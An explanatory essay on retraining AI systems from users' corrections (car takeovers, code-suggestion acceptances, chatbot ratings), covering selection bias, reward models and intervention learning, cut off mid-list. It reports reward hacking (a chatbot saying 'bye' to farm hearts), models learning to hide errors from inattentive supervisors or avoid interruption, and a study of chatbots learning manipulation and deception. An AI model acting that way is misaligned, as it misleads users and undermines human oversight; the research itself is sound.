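# Users as unpaid supervisors: what happens when their corrections retrain AI systems

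## How a user's correction becomes training data

Companies that sell AI products often keep training them after release, and some of the training data comes from users' corrections. Users make a correction whenever they override, reject, edit or give a low rating to an output. They are not paid for this, and they usually do it while busy with something else.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that was steering itself when a sanitation worker stepped into its path. The car did not move over far enough, and the person at the wheel took control. The case is one of thousands from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. In the code editor Cursor, a model proposes the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or ignores it if it is useless. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving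 Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). A ChatGPT user who finds an answer wrong can click thumbs-down.

The driver's position is unusual because the law and the manufacturer expect the correction. The car's driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver must watch the road, which makes it Level 2 on the driving automation scale published by the engineering body SAE. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety file for European regulators, stresses that the level describes how the designers divide responsibility, not how capable the software is. A car that can cross a whole city unaided is still Level 2 if its maker intends the driver to supervise. In Tesla's cars, the driver takes over by braking, steering or pressing a scroll wheel. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page holds the driver responsible for speed and control at all times.

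### From a reaction to a new version

The process has the same outline in a car, a code editor and a chatbot. The system acts, and the user reacts or does nothing. A reaction may be explicit feedback, a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down. More often it is implicit feedback, behaviour that somebody later interprets as a judgement. For example, a programmer deletes code she had accepted, a chatbot user copies an answer, or a driver turns the wheel to avoid a pedestrian. The driver is trying to miss the pedestrian, and an engineer later interprets the turn as a judgement of the software. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, lists other implicit signals, including the mood of the user's next message and whether the user comes back the following day.

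The product then logs what happened, producing usage data that engineers call telemetry. The cars that Ren and colleagues studied save the camera and laser-scanner data, the path the software had planned and the path the human drove, from 30 seconds before each takeover to 30 seconds after. Even a log this detailed can be ambiguous about the correction. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) builds its dataset from the moment the log switches from "engaged" to "disengaged", and cautions that this moment need not coincide with the driver's first input. A disengagement is any end of automated control, whether the driver or the system caused it, while an intervention is a driver's choice to take control back. Counting switches gives the number of disengagements, which may be a good deal larger than the number of interventions.

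Next comes filtering and labelling, where silence acquires a meaning. Han and colleagues worked with the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer. An answer with a heart received the label 1 and an answer without one the label 0. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the zeros cover answers that users hated, answers they found perfectly good and answers they never finished reading. (The team raised the share of hearts to a tenth of its million training examples, which makes the positive cases easier to learn from but does nothing to sort out the zeros.)

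Ren and colleagues had to make a comparable choice. They discarded clips with missing sensor data or broken trajectories, which left 11,162 takeovers, and treated the last six seconds before each takeover as suspect. They treated the car's driving earlier in the clip as normal and suitable to learn from. If a driver takes over ten seconds after the car makes a mistake, the mistake is therefore included among the examples of good driving.

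Finally, the engineers adjust the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and release the new version to the same users. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect reactions to it, whereas most developers of language models, according to Jackson and colleagues, release a new model every few months. Ren and colleagues tested their retrained model only in simulation and present delivery to customers' cars as a next step. When a retrained model does reach users, their next corrections concern its behaviour, and it can repeat mistakes it learned because users had failed to correct them earlier.

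### Flag, example, reward

A correction can enter this process in three ways, and they make very different demands on its quality.

The least demanding use of a correction is as a flag for engineers. A person reviews what happened and decides what, if anything, to change, so a mistaken flag takes up some of an engineer's time. Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice* describes using diagnostic logs this way, to find and fix software problems. Flags can also be used in bulk. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down totals when it tries out a candidate model on a small number of users.

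A correction can serve as an example to imitate only if it contains a better action. Imitation learning adjusts a model's parameters until its output resembles what a human did in the same situation. A driver's swerve or a programmer's rewritten line can be used this way, but a thumbs-down cannot, because it does not include a better answer to copy.

Ren and colleagues show why imitating a driver's correction is hard even when the driver's path is recorded. Their model plans six seconds ahead. If a takeover happens within those six seconds, the recorded path contains the software's mistake followed by the human's rescue, and a model that copies it learns to make the mistake and recover late. Some drivers also take over when the software's plan was fine. The team therefore made copies of each human manoeuvre with the start moved 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and added variants of the software's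 own plans in case the driver had no good reason to step in. A separate model learned to score these candidates from examples of good driving and by giving lower scores to paths that led to a takeover. The best candidate replaced the recorded path only if it scored clearly higher, which happened about a third of the time.

The team then ran each version through 587 simulated scenes, counting a run as a success if the car hit nothing and its output passed automated checks. The model already in the cars succeeded in 70.87% of them. Training it to imitate the takeovers raised the rate to 75.30%, and training it to imitate the repaired paths raised it to 81.60%. Raw corrections therefore helped, but more than half of the improvement came from the engineers' repairs. The other traffic in these scenes follows its recorded course and cannot react to the car, so the percentages are a poor guide to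 success on a real road. The scenes also come from takeover logs, so they test the model only in situations where someone intervened.

The third way is to turn the correction into a reward for reinforcement learning. The model produces an output *a* in a situation *s*, a rule assigns it a numerical reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and training raises the average reward by shifting the parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. This requires only a score, not the right answer, so a click is enough. Jackson and colleagues reward Cursor's model for suggestions that programmers accept and penalise it for those they reject. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in an April 2025 update of ChatGPT, which it soon withdrew.

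Most outputs get no feedback from users, so companies often train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs by predicting how people would judge them. Meta's reward model estimates the probability that a user will give an answer a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. It can score any answer, including ones no user has seen.

Feedback can also be wrong in ways that a model learns to exploit. Users of Meta's chatbot tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. When Han and colleagues gave the predicted heart a large weight in training, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still there. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward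 goes up without the model doing what its designers wanted.

Companies have documented their own use of corrections as rewards for code and chat. For driving, Ren and colleagues, who work at Nanyang Technological University and the carmaker Changan, document the use of takeovers both as examples to learn from and as evidence against the path the car was following beforehand. The use of takeovers from the most famous fleet is less well documented.

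### What is known about Tesla's fleet

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long described customers as teachers. In 2015 he called each driver who used Autopilot, the company's earlier driver-assistance system, an "expert trainer" (Fehrenbacher, *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*, 2015). Axios' *What Tesla knows about you* (2019) quotes him telling analysts that customers train the systems every time they drive. He did not explain in either remark what happens to the data when a driver takes over from the system.

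Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, gave more detail in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). The fleet produces far more driving data than Tesla can store, so software triggers select which clips to keep. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his figure as 500 years of driving every day. Some triggers look for particular kinds of scene, and others compare what the model predicted with what then happened. The rare scenes Elluswamy showed as training material came from manual driving, where there was no system to correct. He also described replaying old failures, such as a car passing too close to a pedestrian, to test whether a newer model does better.

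In its filing for regulators, Tesla describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving. In its spring 2026 release notes, reproduced in EV Inventory's *Tesla 2026.2 Release Notes* (2026), the company mentions a stage of reinforcement learning with hard examples from the fleet and asks drivers to select a reason after they take over. Tesla's *Disclaimers* in the owner's manual state that the car records braking, speed and whether its systems are switched on or off, so a takeover leaves a record even without video. The car sends video for training only if the owner has agreed to share it.

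None of this establishes that Tesla treats a takeover as a negative reward, or uses the driver's path afterwards as an example to copy. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'* infers that drivers' explanations give the company a cleaner training signal, but this is the journalist's inference, not Tesla's description. The inference is sensible, because a takeover is one of the clearest cases of a prediction not matching the outcome, and triggers built to catch such mismatches would probably catch it. But the public evidence that Tesla selects clips because a driver intervened is stronger than the evidence that it trains on the intervention itself.

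### Users, annotators and test drivers

Companies also pay people to produce this kind of data. The standard way to train a chatbot on human judgement uses expert annotators, who learn guidelines and then typically choose the better of two answers. Even with its customers' data, Tesla employed more than 1,000 professional labellers by 2021, according to CleanTechnica's report from a company event. It had brought the work in-house because an outside contractor was slow and produced poor labels.

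Tesla tests the system on roads with an engineering fleet, which by the company's count has driven more than 793,000 miles with it across eight European countries. It also uses trained safety drivers on closed tracks. Tesla's *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) describes marked, company-owned cars with extra sensors that gather data for training and validation.

Customers correct AI systems under different conditions from paid annotators. An annotator has guidelines that define what counts as a fault. A driver is told to stay attentive and not to "become complacent", but under the SAE definition the driver decides when to take over. Two careful drivers can disagree about the same lane change, and both decisions enter the log as corrections. An annotator's whole task is to judge, while a programmer judges a suggestion in passing and a driver must keep watch through long stretches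 with nothing to correct. The company pays the annotator and the test driver, while Tesla's subscribers pay up to $99 a month, which led Electrek to describe them as unpaid quality assurance testers.

Users are still hard to beat as a source on what users like, and Han and colleagues argue that annotators' priorities may differ from those of the people who actually use a chatbot. Users also give far more reactions than a company could pay annotators to produce. But the company knows much less about how any single user's reaction came about. Ren and colleagues' logs mix the two groups, since the person at the wheel may have been an ordinary driver or a safety tester, and the training procedure treats their takeovers alike.

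Corrections are less useful as training data when users leave faults uncorrected, because in most logs an uncorrected fault looks the same as a success. When a system usually works, users may not watch it closely enough to correct its failures. If someone is harmed as a result, the question is whether to blame the user who was supposed to be watching or the company that relied on that user.

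## Statistical models of who corrects and who stays silent

A correction reaches the log only if several things happen in a row. The product has to show the output to somebody, that person has to notice that something is wrong, and she has to think it worth the trouble to act. For a bad output, the probability of a correction is therefore a product:

P(corrected) = P(shown) × P(noticed, if shown) × P(acts, if noticed)

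The second factor is low for a tired driver, and the third is low for a chatbot user who sees that an answer is wrong but just asks again. Users also correct good outputs, as some drivers did in Ren and colleagues' logs, so the model must also include the probability that a user corrects a good output.

When users don't respond to an output, their silence can mean approval, inattention or indifference, as with the answers that Meta's users left without a heart. An output that the product never shows gets no label. Cursor's editor, for example, holds back suggestions that programmers would probably reject, so programmers can't accept or reject them.

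### Ratings from a small minority

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them good. Users rate 1% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, and every rating is honest. (These numbers are invented.) The company receives 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Judging by the ratings, it would estimate that 29% of the answers are good, when the true share is 80%.

Statisticians call this selection bias, an error that arises when the recorded cases differ systematically from all cases. The ratings in the example are also missing not at random, which means that the chance of a rating depends on the value it would have shown. Other patterns of missing ratings do less harm. If users rated 2.8% of all answers, good or bad, the company would still get 28 ratings, and about 80% of them would be positive. If users rated answers about code more often than answers about cooking, but were equally likely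 to rate good and bad answers within each subject, the company could correct the average by weighting each subject properly. Weighting by subject does not correct the average when users rate bad answers more often because they are bad.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not correct the bias caused by users who stay silent. Suppose 80% of answers are good, and users give a thumbs-up to 1% of the good answers and a thumbs-down to 10% of the bad ones. A million answers would then bring 8,000 thumbs-up and 20,000 thumbs-down, so only 29% of the ratings would be positive. The odds that a rating is a thumbs-up equal the odds of a good answer multiplied by the ratio of the two response rates, here 4 × (1% ÷ 10%) = 0.4, and a larger sample doesn't change that ratio.

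The 972 unrated answers are not much use by themselves. Of these, 792 are good and 180 are bad, so 81% are good, almost the same share as among all answers. The company would conclude that 98% of its answers are good if it counted every silence as approval, and 0.8% if it counted every silence as disapproval.

The counts show only that at least 8 of the thousand answers were good and at least 20 were bad. Any share of good answers between those two absurd figures, 0.8% and 98%, therefore fits the log exactly, given suitable response rates. Each row below describes a different chatbot, and all four produce the same ratings.

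| Good answers | Rated, if good | Rated, if bad | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.84% | 40% | 8 | 20 |
| 80% | 1% | 10% | 8 | 20 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 4% | 8 | 20 |
| 29% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 8 | 20 |

User feedback is more reliable for comparing two versions of a product than for measuring one, provided that people respond to both versions in the same way. The unknown ratio of response rates then cancels out, and a larger share of thumbs-up means a better model. OpenAI's comparisons of thumbs-up and thumbs-down totals for candidate models depend on something like this assumption. It fails if a new version changes how people respond as well as the number of mistakes.

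### Fewer interventions and more uncaught errors

Such a change would matter most in supervised driving. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that version one of a driver-assistance system makes 100 errors over some distance and drivers catch 90% of them. Version two makes 50 errors over the same distance, but its drivers have relaxed and catch only 50%.

| | Errors | Share caught | Interventions | Uncaught errors |
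|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version one | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Version two | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |

Interventions fall by 72% although errors fall by only half, so a company that counts interventions overstates its progress. Meanwhile, uncaught errors, which are the dangerous ones, rise from 10 to 25, making the product more dangerous even though the software is better. With half as many errors, uncaught errors rise whenever the catch rate drops below 80%.

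In this example, if engineers treat uninterrupted driving as good driving, a tenth of version one's errors and half of version two's enter the training data as acceptable behaviour. The errors logged as corrections are the ones that even an inattentive driver notices, so a model trained on them learns most about obvious mistakes.

All of this depends on the catch rate falling as the system improves. Experiments have measured lapses of attention in people who monitor automation, but the fall from 90% to 50% is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple.

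### What song ratings taught researchers

People who build recommender systems, which predict the songs or films a user will like, had to deal with missing ratings long before chatbots had a thumbs-down button. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2006 survey in which users of Yahoo's internet radio service rated ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000. Four- and five-star ratings were many times more common among the ratings the same listeners had given voluntarily than among their ratings of the random songs.

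Marlin and colleagues used the two sets to estimate the chance that a listener had rated a given song. It was about 1% for songs that the listener would give one or two stars and 22.5% for five-star songs. This bias ran in the opposite direction to the invented chatbot's, so dissatisfied people are not always the ones who speak. Yet 78% of the listeners reported that they rated songs they hated "very often". These results can both be true if the service seldom played songs that listeners hated, since listeners could steer their stations towards music they liked. In that case, the 1% reflects what the service played more than listeners' willingness to rate it.

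A model that ignored the missing ratings was off by 1.21 stars on average when it predicted the randomly chosen songs. A model that included the estimated response probabilities was off by 0.71. Those probabilities were estimated from the random ratings of only 400 other listeners. When the model adjusted them using the voluntary ratings alone, its error never came close to 0.71, even with the good estimates as a starting assumption. It ended up treating almost every missing rating as a two.

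Once the response probabilities are known, the correction is simple. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) weight each observed case by the inverse of its propensity, the probability that it would be observed. In the chatbot example, each thumbs-up counts as 100 good answers and each thumbs-down as 10 bad ones, so 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down give the original 800 good answers and 200 bad ones. The method requires every case to have some chance of being observed. A suggestion the product never shows has a propensity of zero, so weighting cannot correct for its absence.

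On the Yahoo data, weighting reduced the average error from 1.15 to 0.81 stars, with propensities that again relied on a small random sample. Schnabel and colleagues also had 290 paid online workers shop for a coat, and this time estimated propensities without a random sample, from facts such as the shopper's age and the type of coat. The error fell from 0.92 to 0.86. A smaller gain is what one would expect without a random sample, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to that.

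The same researchers showed that selection bias can cause an evaluation to rank the worse of two models higher. In a simulation with film ratings, one model predicted five stars for many films that users would have given one star. The other made a milder error, predicting five stars for films that users would have given four. The usual evaluation ranked the first model higher because the data contained few one-star ratings, so it missed most of that model's worst errors.

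For corrections to AI systems, the propensities are unknown. Search engines have an equivalent problem with clicks, since a user clicks on a result only if they saw it and it was relevant. *Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves when the click log is enough to separate relevance from whether the user saw the result. Roughly, the same documents have to appear in different positions on the page, with enough overlap to link all the positions together. If every document always appears under its own unique circumstances, a model can predict each click perfectly and still be wrong about which documents are relevant. As a remedy, the paper proposes deliberately swapping the positions of some documents.

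*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion for data in which some positive cases are labelled and all other cases are unlabelled. In medical records, the paper's example, a missing diagnosis may mean that the patient is healthy or that she never saw a doctor. If all positive cases have the same chance of a label, treating the unlabelled ones as negative still ranks cases correctly by how likely they are to be positive, because every estimate is too low by the same factor. Meta's hearts would have been usable as training data if they had met this condition, but users gave them more readily at the end of a conversation. If the chance of a label can vary in any way, it is impossible to tell whether some kinds of case are rarely labelled because few of them are positive or because few of the positive ones get a label.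 Bekker and colleagues therefore require the chance of a label to depend on fewer attributes than the classification does.

### ImplicitRM and the uncopied answer

ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models from behaviour such as copying, tries to work out what silence meant in each case. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, start from the equation

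feedback = preference × action

in which every term is 0 or 1. The log records a copy only if the user liked the answer and was also inclined to act. This divides all answers into four groups, three of which look identical in the log.

| Group | Liked the answer | Inclined to act | Copy in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | yes | yes | yes |
| Negative and active | no | yes | no |
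| Positive and passive | yes | no | no |
| Negative and passive | no | no | no |

The motivation is that users' inclination to act varies with the task. People often copy a good answer to a factual question into a document, but they rarely copy anything from a casual chat, even if they enjoyed it. An uncopied answer should therefore count against the model when the user asked a factual question, but hardly at all in a casual chat.

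ImplicitRM has two estimators, both small neural networks that sit on top of a frozen language model. One gives the probability *p* that the user liked the answer, and the other gives the probability *t* that she was inclined to act. If she copied it, the answer counts as fully positive. If she did not, the probability that she liked it anyway is

*w* = *p*(1 − *t*) / (1 − *pt*)

If an answer has *p* = 0.8 in a casual chat where *t* = 0.25, *w* is 0.75, so the uncopied answer still counts as three quarters of a positive example. With the same *p*, *w* drops to 0.29 for a factual question where *t* = 0.9.

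Training then uses the standard loss for a yes-or-no prediction, with *w* in place of the unknown true answer:

loss = −average of [*w* log *p* + (1 − *w*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *w* is 1 for copied answers. A matching loss trains the estimate of *t*. The procedure alternates between working out the group probabilities and adjusting the two networks, holding the probabilities fixed during each adjustment. Bekker and colleagues had derived the same formula for *w* in 2018.

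The paper's main theorem states that this loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss computed from users' true preferences, if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. This condition is hard to meet because the log does not record the group probabilities. Suppose users copy 20% of the answers of a certain kind. They might like 80% of them and copy a quarter of those, or like 25% and copy four fifths of those. Both pairs multiply to 20%. If the networks start from either pair, the average *w* equals the current *p*, so training does not move them away from it. The theorem holds for the correct pair, but the data don't show which pair is correct.

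Extra assumptions can help identify which pair is correct. The proof in the appendix assumes that preference and action are independent for a given prompt and answer, but both pairs above satisfy that assumption, so it cannot distinguish them. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two factors can be separated if both follow a logistic curve with different parameters. ImplicitRM's networks are more flexible than logistic curves. They also receive the same description of each prompt and answer, so they do not meet Bekker and colleagues' requirement that the inclination to act depend on fewer attributes than the preference. ImplicitRM may still work in practice, since neural networks tend towards some solutions more than others, but the theorem does not explain why it would.

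The evidence that this approach works comes from simulated feedback. Wang and colleagues took three public datasets in which people or GPT-4 had scored chatbot answers, converted each score to a label of good or bad, and hid most of the labels. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels explained by a reward model's predictions.

| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
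|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Treating silence as dislike, the naive approach, clearly worked badly in these tests, and older methods also achieve most of the improvement over it. A rival method had a lower average absolute error than ImplicitRM on two of the three datasets. ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive approach also shrank as feedback became more plentiful. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when a tenth of the good answers received feedback and about 0.10 when nine tenths did. Chatbots trained with ImplicitRM's reward model gave safe responses more often, as judged by another language model. One chatbot's safety score on the HarmBench test rose from 0.84 with the naive reward model to 0.93 with ImplicitRM's.

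The simulated users were much simpler than the users who motivated the method. They were inclined to act based only on whether the answer was good, and the researchers then hid or revealed labels at random to reach the desired amount of feedback. As the appendix describes it, every good answer was equally likely to have a recorded copy, whether it came from a factual question or a casual chat, which makes this the easy case. The results therefore support the claim that silence should not count as dislike, but they provide little evidence that ImplicitRM can detect which kinds of answer people tend to leave uncopied.

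### Weighting ratings by topic

A company may only want to know how good its chatbot is overall. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, by Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco (2026), estimates this the way pollsters do. The method groups conversations by topic, uses the ratings to estimate the share of good answers in each topic, and averages those estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. If coding questions make up a fifth of conversations but half of the ratings, they count for a fifth of the average.

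This removes the bias that comes from some topics attracting more ratings, but not the bias that comes from dissatisfied users responding more often within a topic. The researchers measured the effect of this second bias in a simulation that used 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback. They counted an answer as good if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10, which made the true share of good answers 62.5%. Software sorted the prompts into 18 topics and discarded nearly half because they fit none of them. Each topic received a random response rate between 2% and 12% for satisfied users, and a random multiplier on that rate for dissatisfied users. The table gives the error of three estimates, in percentage points, as the largest permitted multiplier rises.

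| Largest multiplier | Plain average of ratings | Weighted by topic | With assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

(The paper's abstract puts the error of the plain average at 25 to 43 points, which does not match the 2.5 in its results.) The last column shows the model the researchers recommend. It does best when dissatisfied users respond more often, but when everyone responds equally often it does worse than no correction, because it corrects for a bias that is not there.

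Morandi and Viswanathan explain the other models' failure with the same algebra used for the invented chatbot. Each topic has only two counts, the number of ratings and the number of positive ones, but three unknowns: its quality and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. When the largest multiplier was 10, the five models they fitted to the same feedback gave estimates of the share of good answers that ranged from 30% to 85%. Choosing the model that best predicts the feedback does not solve the problem, because topic weighting scored almost as well on that test as the recommended model but missed the true quality by 26 points.

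The recommended model fills in the missing information with outside assumptions. It assumes that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with wide margins around both figures. The test favored the model, because 7% is the midpoint of the range from which the simulator drew its response rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 repetitions, but they were typically 40 points wide, reflecting how uncertain the estimates were. Topic weighting produced intervals about 6 points wide that never contained the true value.

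A real company would have to estimate these response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest reading them off the dashboard, but a dashboard shows thumbs-up per conversation, which is the response rate multiplied by the unknown share of good answers. To get around this, they assume that about half of all answers are good. For the invented chatbot, which gets thumbs-up on 0.8% of answers and thumbs-down on 2%, that assumption gives response rates of 1.6% and 4%. Using those rates to estimate the share of good answers simply returns the assumed 50%, when the true share was 80%.

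They reply that the wide margins absorb the error for any quality between 30% and 70%, which they consider a broader range than any commercial product needs. Yet their paper opens with a deployed system whose ratings suggested 34% quality but whose "recovered" quality, 83%, falls outside that range. The 83% comes from an earlier publication that Morandi co-wrote, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025). A correction produced this number, and the core method of that publication is the topic weighting that did badly in the simulation. The 83% is best treated as an illustration of how far a correction can move an estimate.

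### Random audits

In principle, the company can easily obtain the missing quantity by drawing outputs at random, whether or not anybody reacted to them, and having somebody judge each one. In a random sample of 200 answers from the invented chatbot, it would find about 160 good ones, or 80%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. This is a far better estimate than a million voluntary ratings can give.

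An audit also makes the voluntary ratings more useful. Once the company knows that about 80% of answers are good, it can work out that users rate 1% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, and weight later ratings accordingly. The Yahoo study did much the same with its 400 listeners. The company needs to recheck the weights from time to time, since a redesigned button or a new group of users can change who responds. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing their estimate with a small set of human-judged conversations where one exists.

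Audits are harder for driving because errors are rare. If version two's 25 uncaught errors lie among 100,000 short clips in which nobody intervened, a reviewer who watches 1,000 random clips will most likely find none. The company can instead review every clip with hard braking and a random one in a hundred of the rest, counting each of the randomly chosen clips a hundred times. This weighting is valid because the company set the sampling probabilities itself. The review is still expensive, and rare errors in ordinary-looking clips will still make the estimate imprecise.

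Choosing who should judge the answers is also difficult. Han and colleagues argue that paid reviewers may disagree with users about what makes a good answer. Asking randomly chosen users avoids this problem, but some will ignore the request, and those who reply may again be unusual. Even the Yahoo study, which used a random sample of songs, relied on volunteer listeners.

None of these models contains evidence about how real users behave. In both 2026 papers, the researchers wrote the rule that decides which simulated users stay silent, and the supervision example is based on the assumption that drivers relax. If version two's drivers caught 85% of its 50 errors, they would miss seven or eight, fewer than the ten missed with version one. If they caught only 50%, they would miss 25. To learn which rate is more realistic, researchers would have to observe people supervising a system that seldom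 fails.

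## Training experiments with simulated and recorded users

Researchers can find out what a model learns from corrections by training one on them. They usually either simulate the users, which lets them control how the users react, or use old conversation logs, in which real people were talking to a different model. In robotics, where this work began, the corrections usually came from an expert who watched the robot practise.

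### Robots that learn from interventions

A model that imitates recorded driving is trained only on situations that human drivers get into. Once it drifts towards the kerb, it has no examples to follow, so it makes a bigger mistake and drifts further. If such a model errs with probability ε at each step, the total penalty for its mistakes over *T* steps can grow as fast as ε*T*².

In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The model drives, and an expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The researchers add her answers to the earlier examples, retrain the model and repeat. The total error then grows only in proportion to *T*, provided that the expert could recover from any single mistake with little further error. In a kart-racing game, the model never fell off the track after 15 rounds of this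 training. Training on extra laps of ordinary expert driving hardly helped, because those laps contained few recoveries.

DAgger is demanding for the expert, who has to supply the right steering angle at every moment without feeling the car respond. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), which Michael Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, the expert watches the model drive, takes control when the situation looks unsafe and returns control when it is safe again. Only her driving enters the training data. On a simulated road with parked cars, this led to fewer collisions and road departures than DAgger or plain imitation. Her role resembles that of a customer using a driver-assistance system, except that she was an expert with nothing else to do, and HG-DAgger does not treat the stretches without an intervention as good driving.

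DAgger-style methods copy the human, so they need someone who performs the task well. RLIF, introduced by Jianlan Luo and colleagues in 2023, needs only someone who knows when to step in. The robot receives a reward of −1 when the person intervenes and 0 the rest of the time, and it learns through reinforcement learning to avoid interventions. RLIF outperformed DAgger-style methods in simulation and on real robot arms that inserted pegs and unfolded cloth. Its advantage was largest when the person taking over was not very good at the task.

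More recent robot-learning work combines corrections with other evidence. HIL-SERL, which Luo and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, trained robot arms for one to two and a half hours on jobs such as fitting a memory module into a motherboard. The arms succeeded almost every time, about twice as often as arms that only imitated people. A detector that recognised finished tasks supplied the reward, so interventions carried no penalty. The researchers advise operators against long interventions that finish the job, because the robot then overestimates how well it was doing beforehand.

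Later that year, Physical Intelligence reported a similar combination in π\*0.6, a model that controls robots. The company treated every human correction as a good action and judged the robot's own actions by how the attempt turned out. On the hardest tasks, including making espresso, the robot got more than twice as much done in a given time. Engineers in Ren and colleagues' 2026 driving study also went beyond the raw corrections by repairing the drivers' paths before the model copied them. These studies make a good case for human corrections as training data, but the robotics experiments relied on trained operators and a reliable way to tell whether the task had succeeded.

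### How a penalty can teach a model to hide errors

A learner penalised for interventions can reduce the penalty either by making fewer errors or by making errors that drivers are less likely to notice and correct. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a car can handle a junction in two ways. When it drives abruptly, it makes 5 errors per 100 junctions and the driver catches all 5. When it drives smoothly, it makes 10 errors per 100 junctions, but they are harder to notice and the driver catches only 4. The learner is penalised less for driving smoothly, although it makes twice as many errors and six go uncaught.

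The car can learn this by trying both styles and receiving fewer penalties for one of them, without any concept of the driver's attention. Needless takeovers also distort learning, since a driver who grabs the wheel at every lane change teaches the car to stay behind lorries.

RLIF's mathematical analysis rules out most of this by assuming that people intervene mainly when their own action would be clearly better than the robot's. This assumption is reasonable for an operator beside a robot arm, but much less so for a commuter an hour into an uneventful drive.

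### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

An intervention can change what a model learns even without a penalty. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside to fetch more. Fetching earns a larger reward, but when it rains the operator has to stop the robot and bring it indoors. The robot may then learn to stay inside, although nobody meant to discourage it from going out.

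Whether it does depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of an action. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, update their estimates towards different targets:

Q-learning: *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Sarsa: *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next situation and γ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning takes the maximum over all possible next actions *a*′, whereas Sarsa uses the action that actually followed. For example, sorting might earn 6 and fetching 10, with the operator interrupting half of the trips outside, which then earn nothing. If we ignore the discount, Sarsa values going outside at 5, the average of 10 and 0, so the robot stays inside and sorts. Q-learning values going outside at 10, because it counts the best available action, fetching the box, even when the operator prevents it.

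Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, given unlimited experience, learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it. Sarsa does not, although a modified version does. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and a learner that keeps trying every action in each of them, so interruptions must not permanently block any part of the environment. Interruptions must also not change the reward. RLIF deliberately breaks this condition, and a Q-learner that loses a point at every intervention will try to avoid interventions like any other learner.

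### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs

Chatbot users rarely take over from the system, but a thumbs-down penalizes it as a takeover would. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns when it is trained only to please users who sometimes reward the wrong thing.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model held 160 conversations per environment, while a second language model played the users and scored the replies. The researchers treated the best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these with KTO, an algorithm that makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing two answers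 to the same question. They repeated the process with each new version until satisfaction stopped rising.

The team built four environments, each with thousands of opening situations written by another model.

- In the therapy environment, users describe a problem such as drinking or gambling and approve of replies that encourage them.
- In the booking environment, users ask for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot sees.
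- In the advice environment, users wonder whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who try it have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
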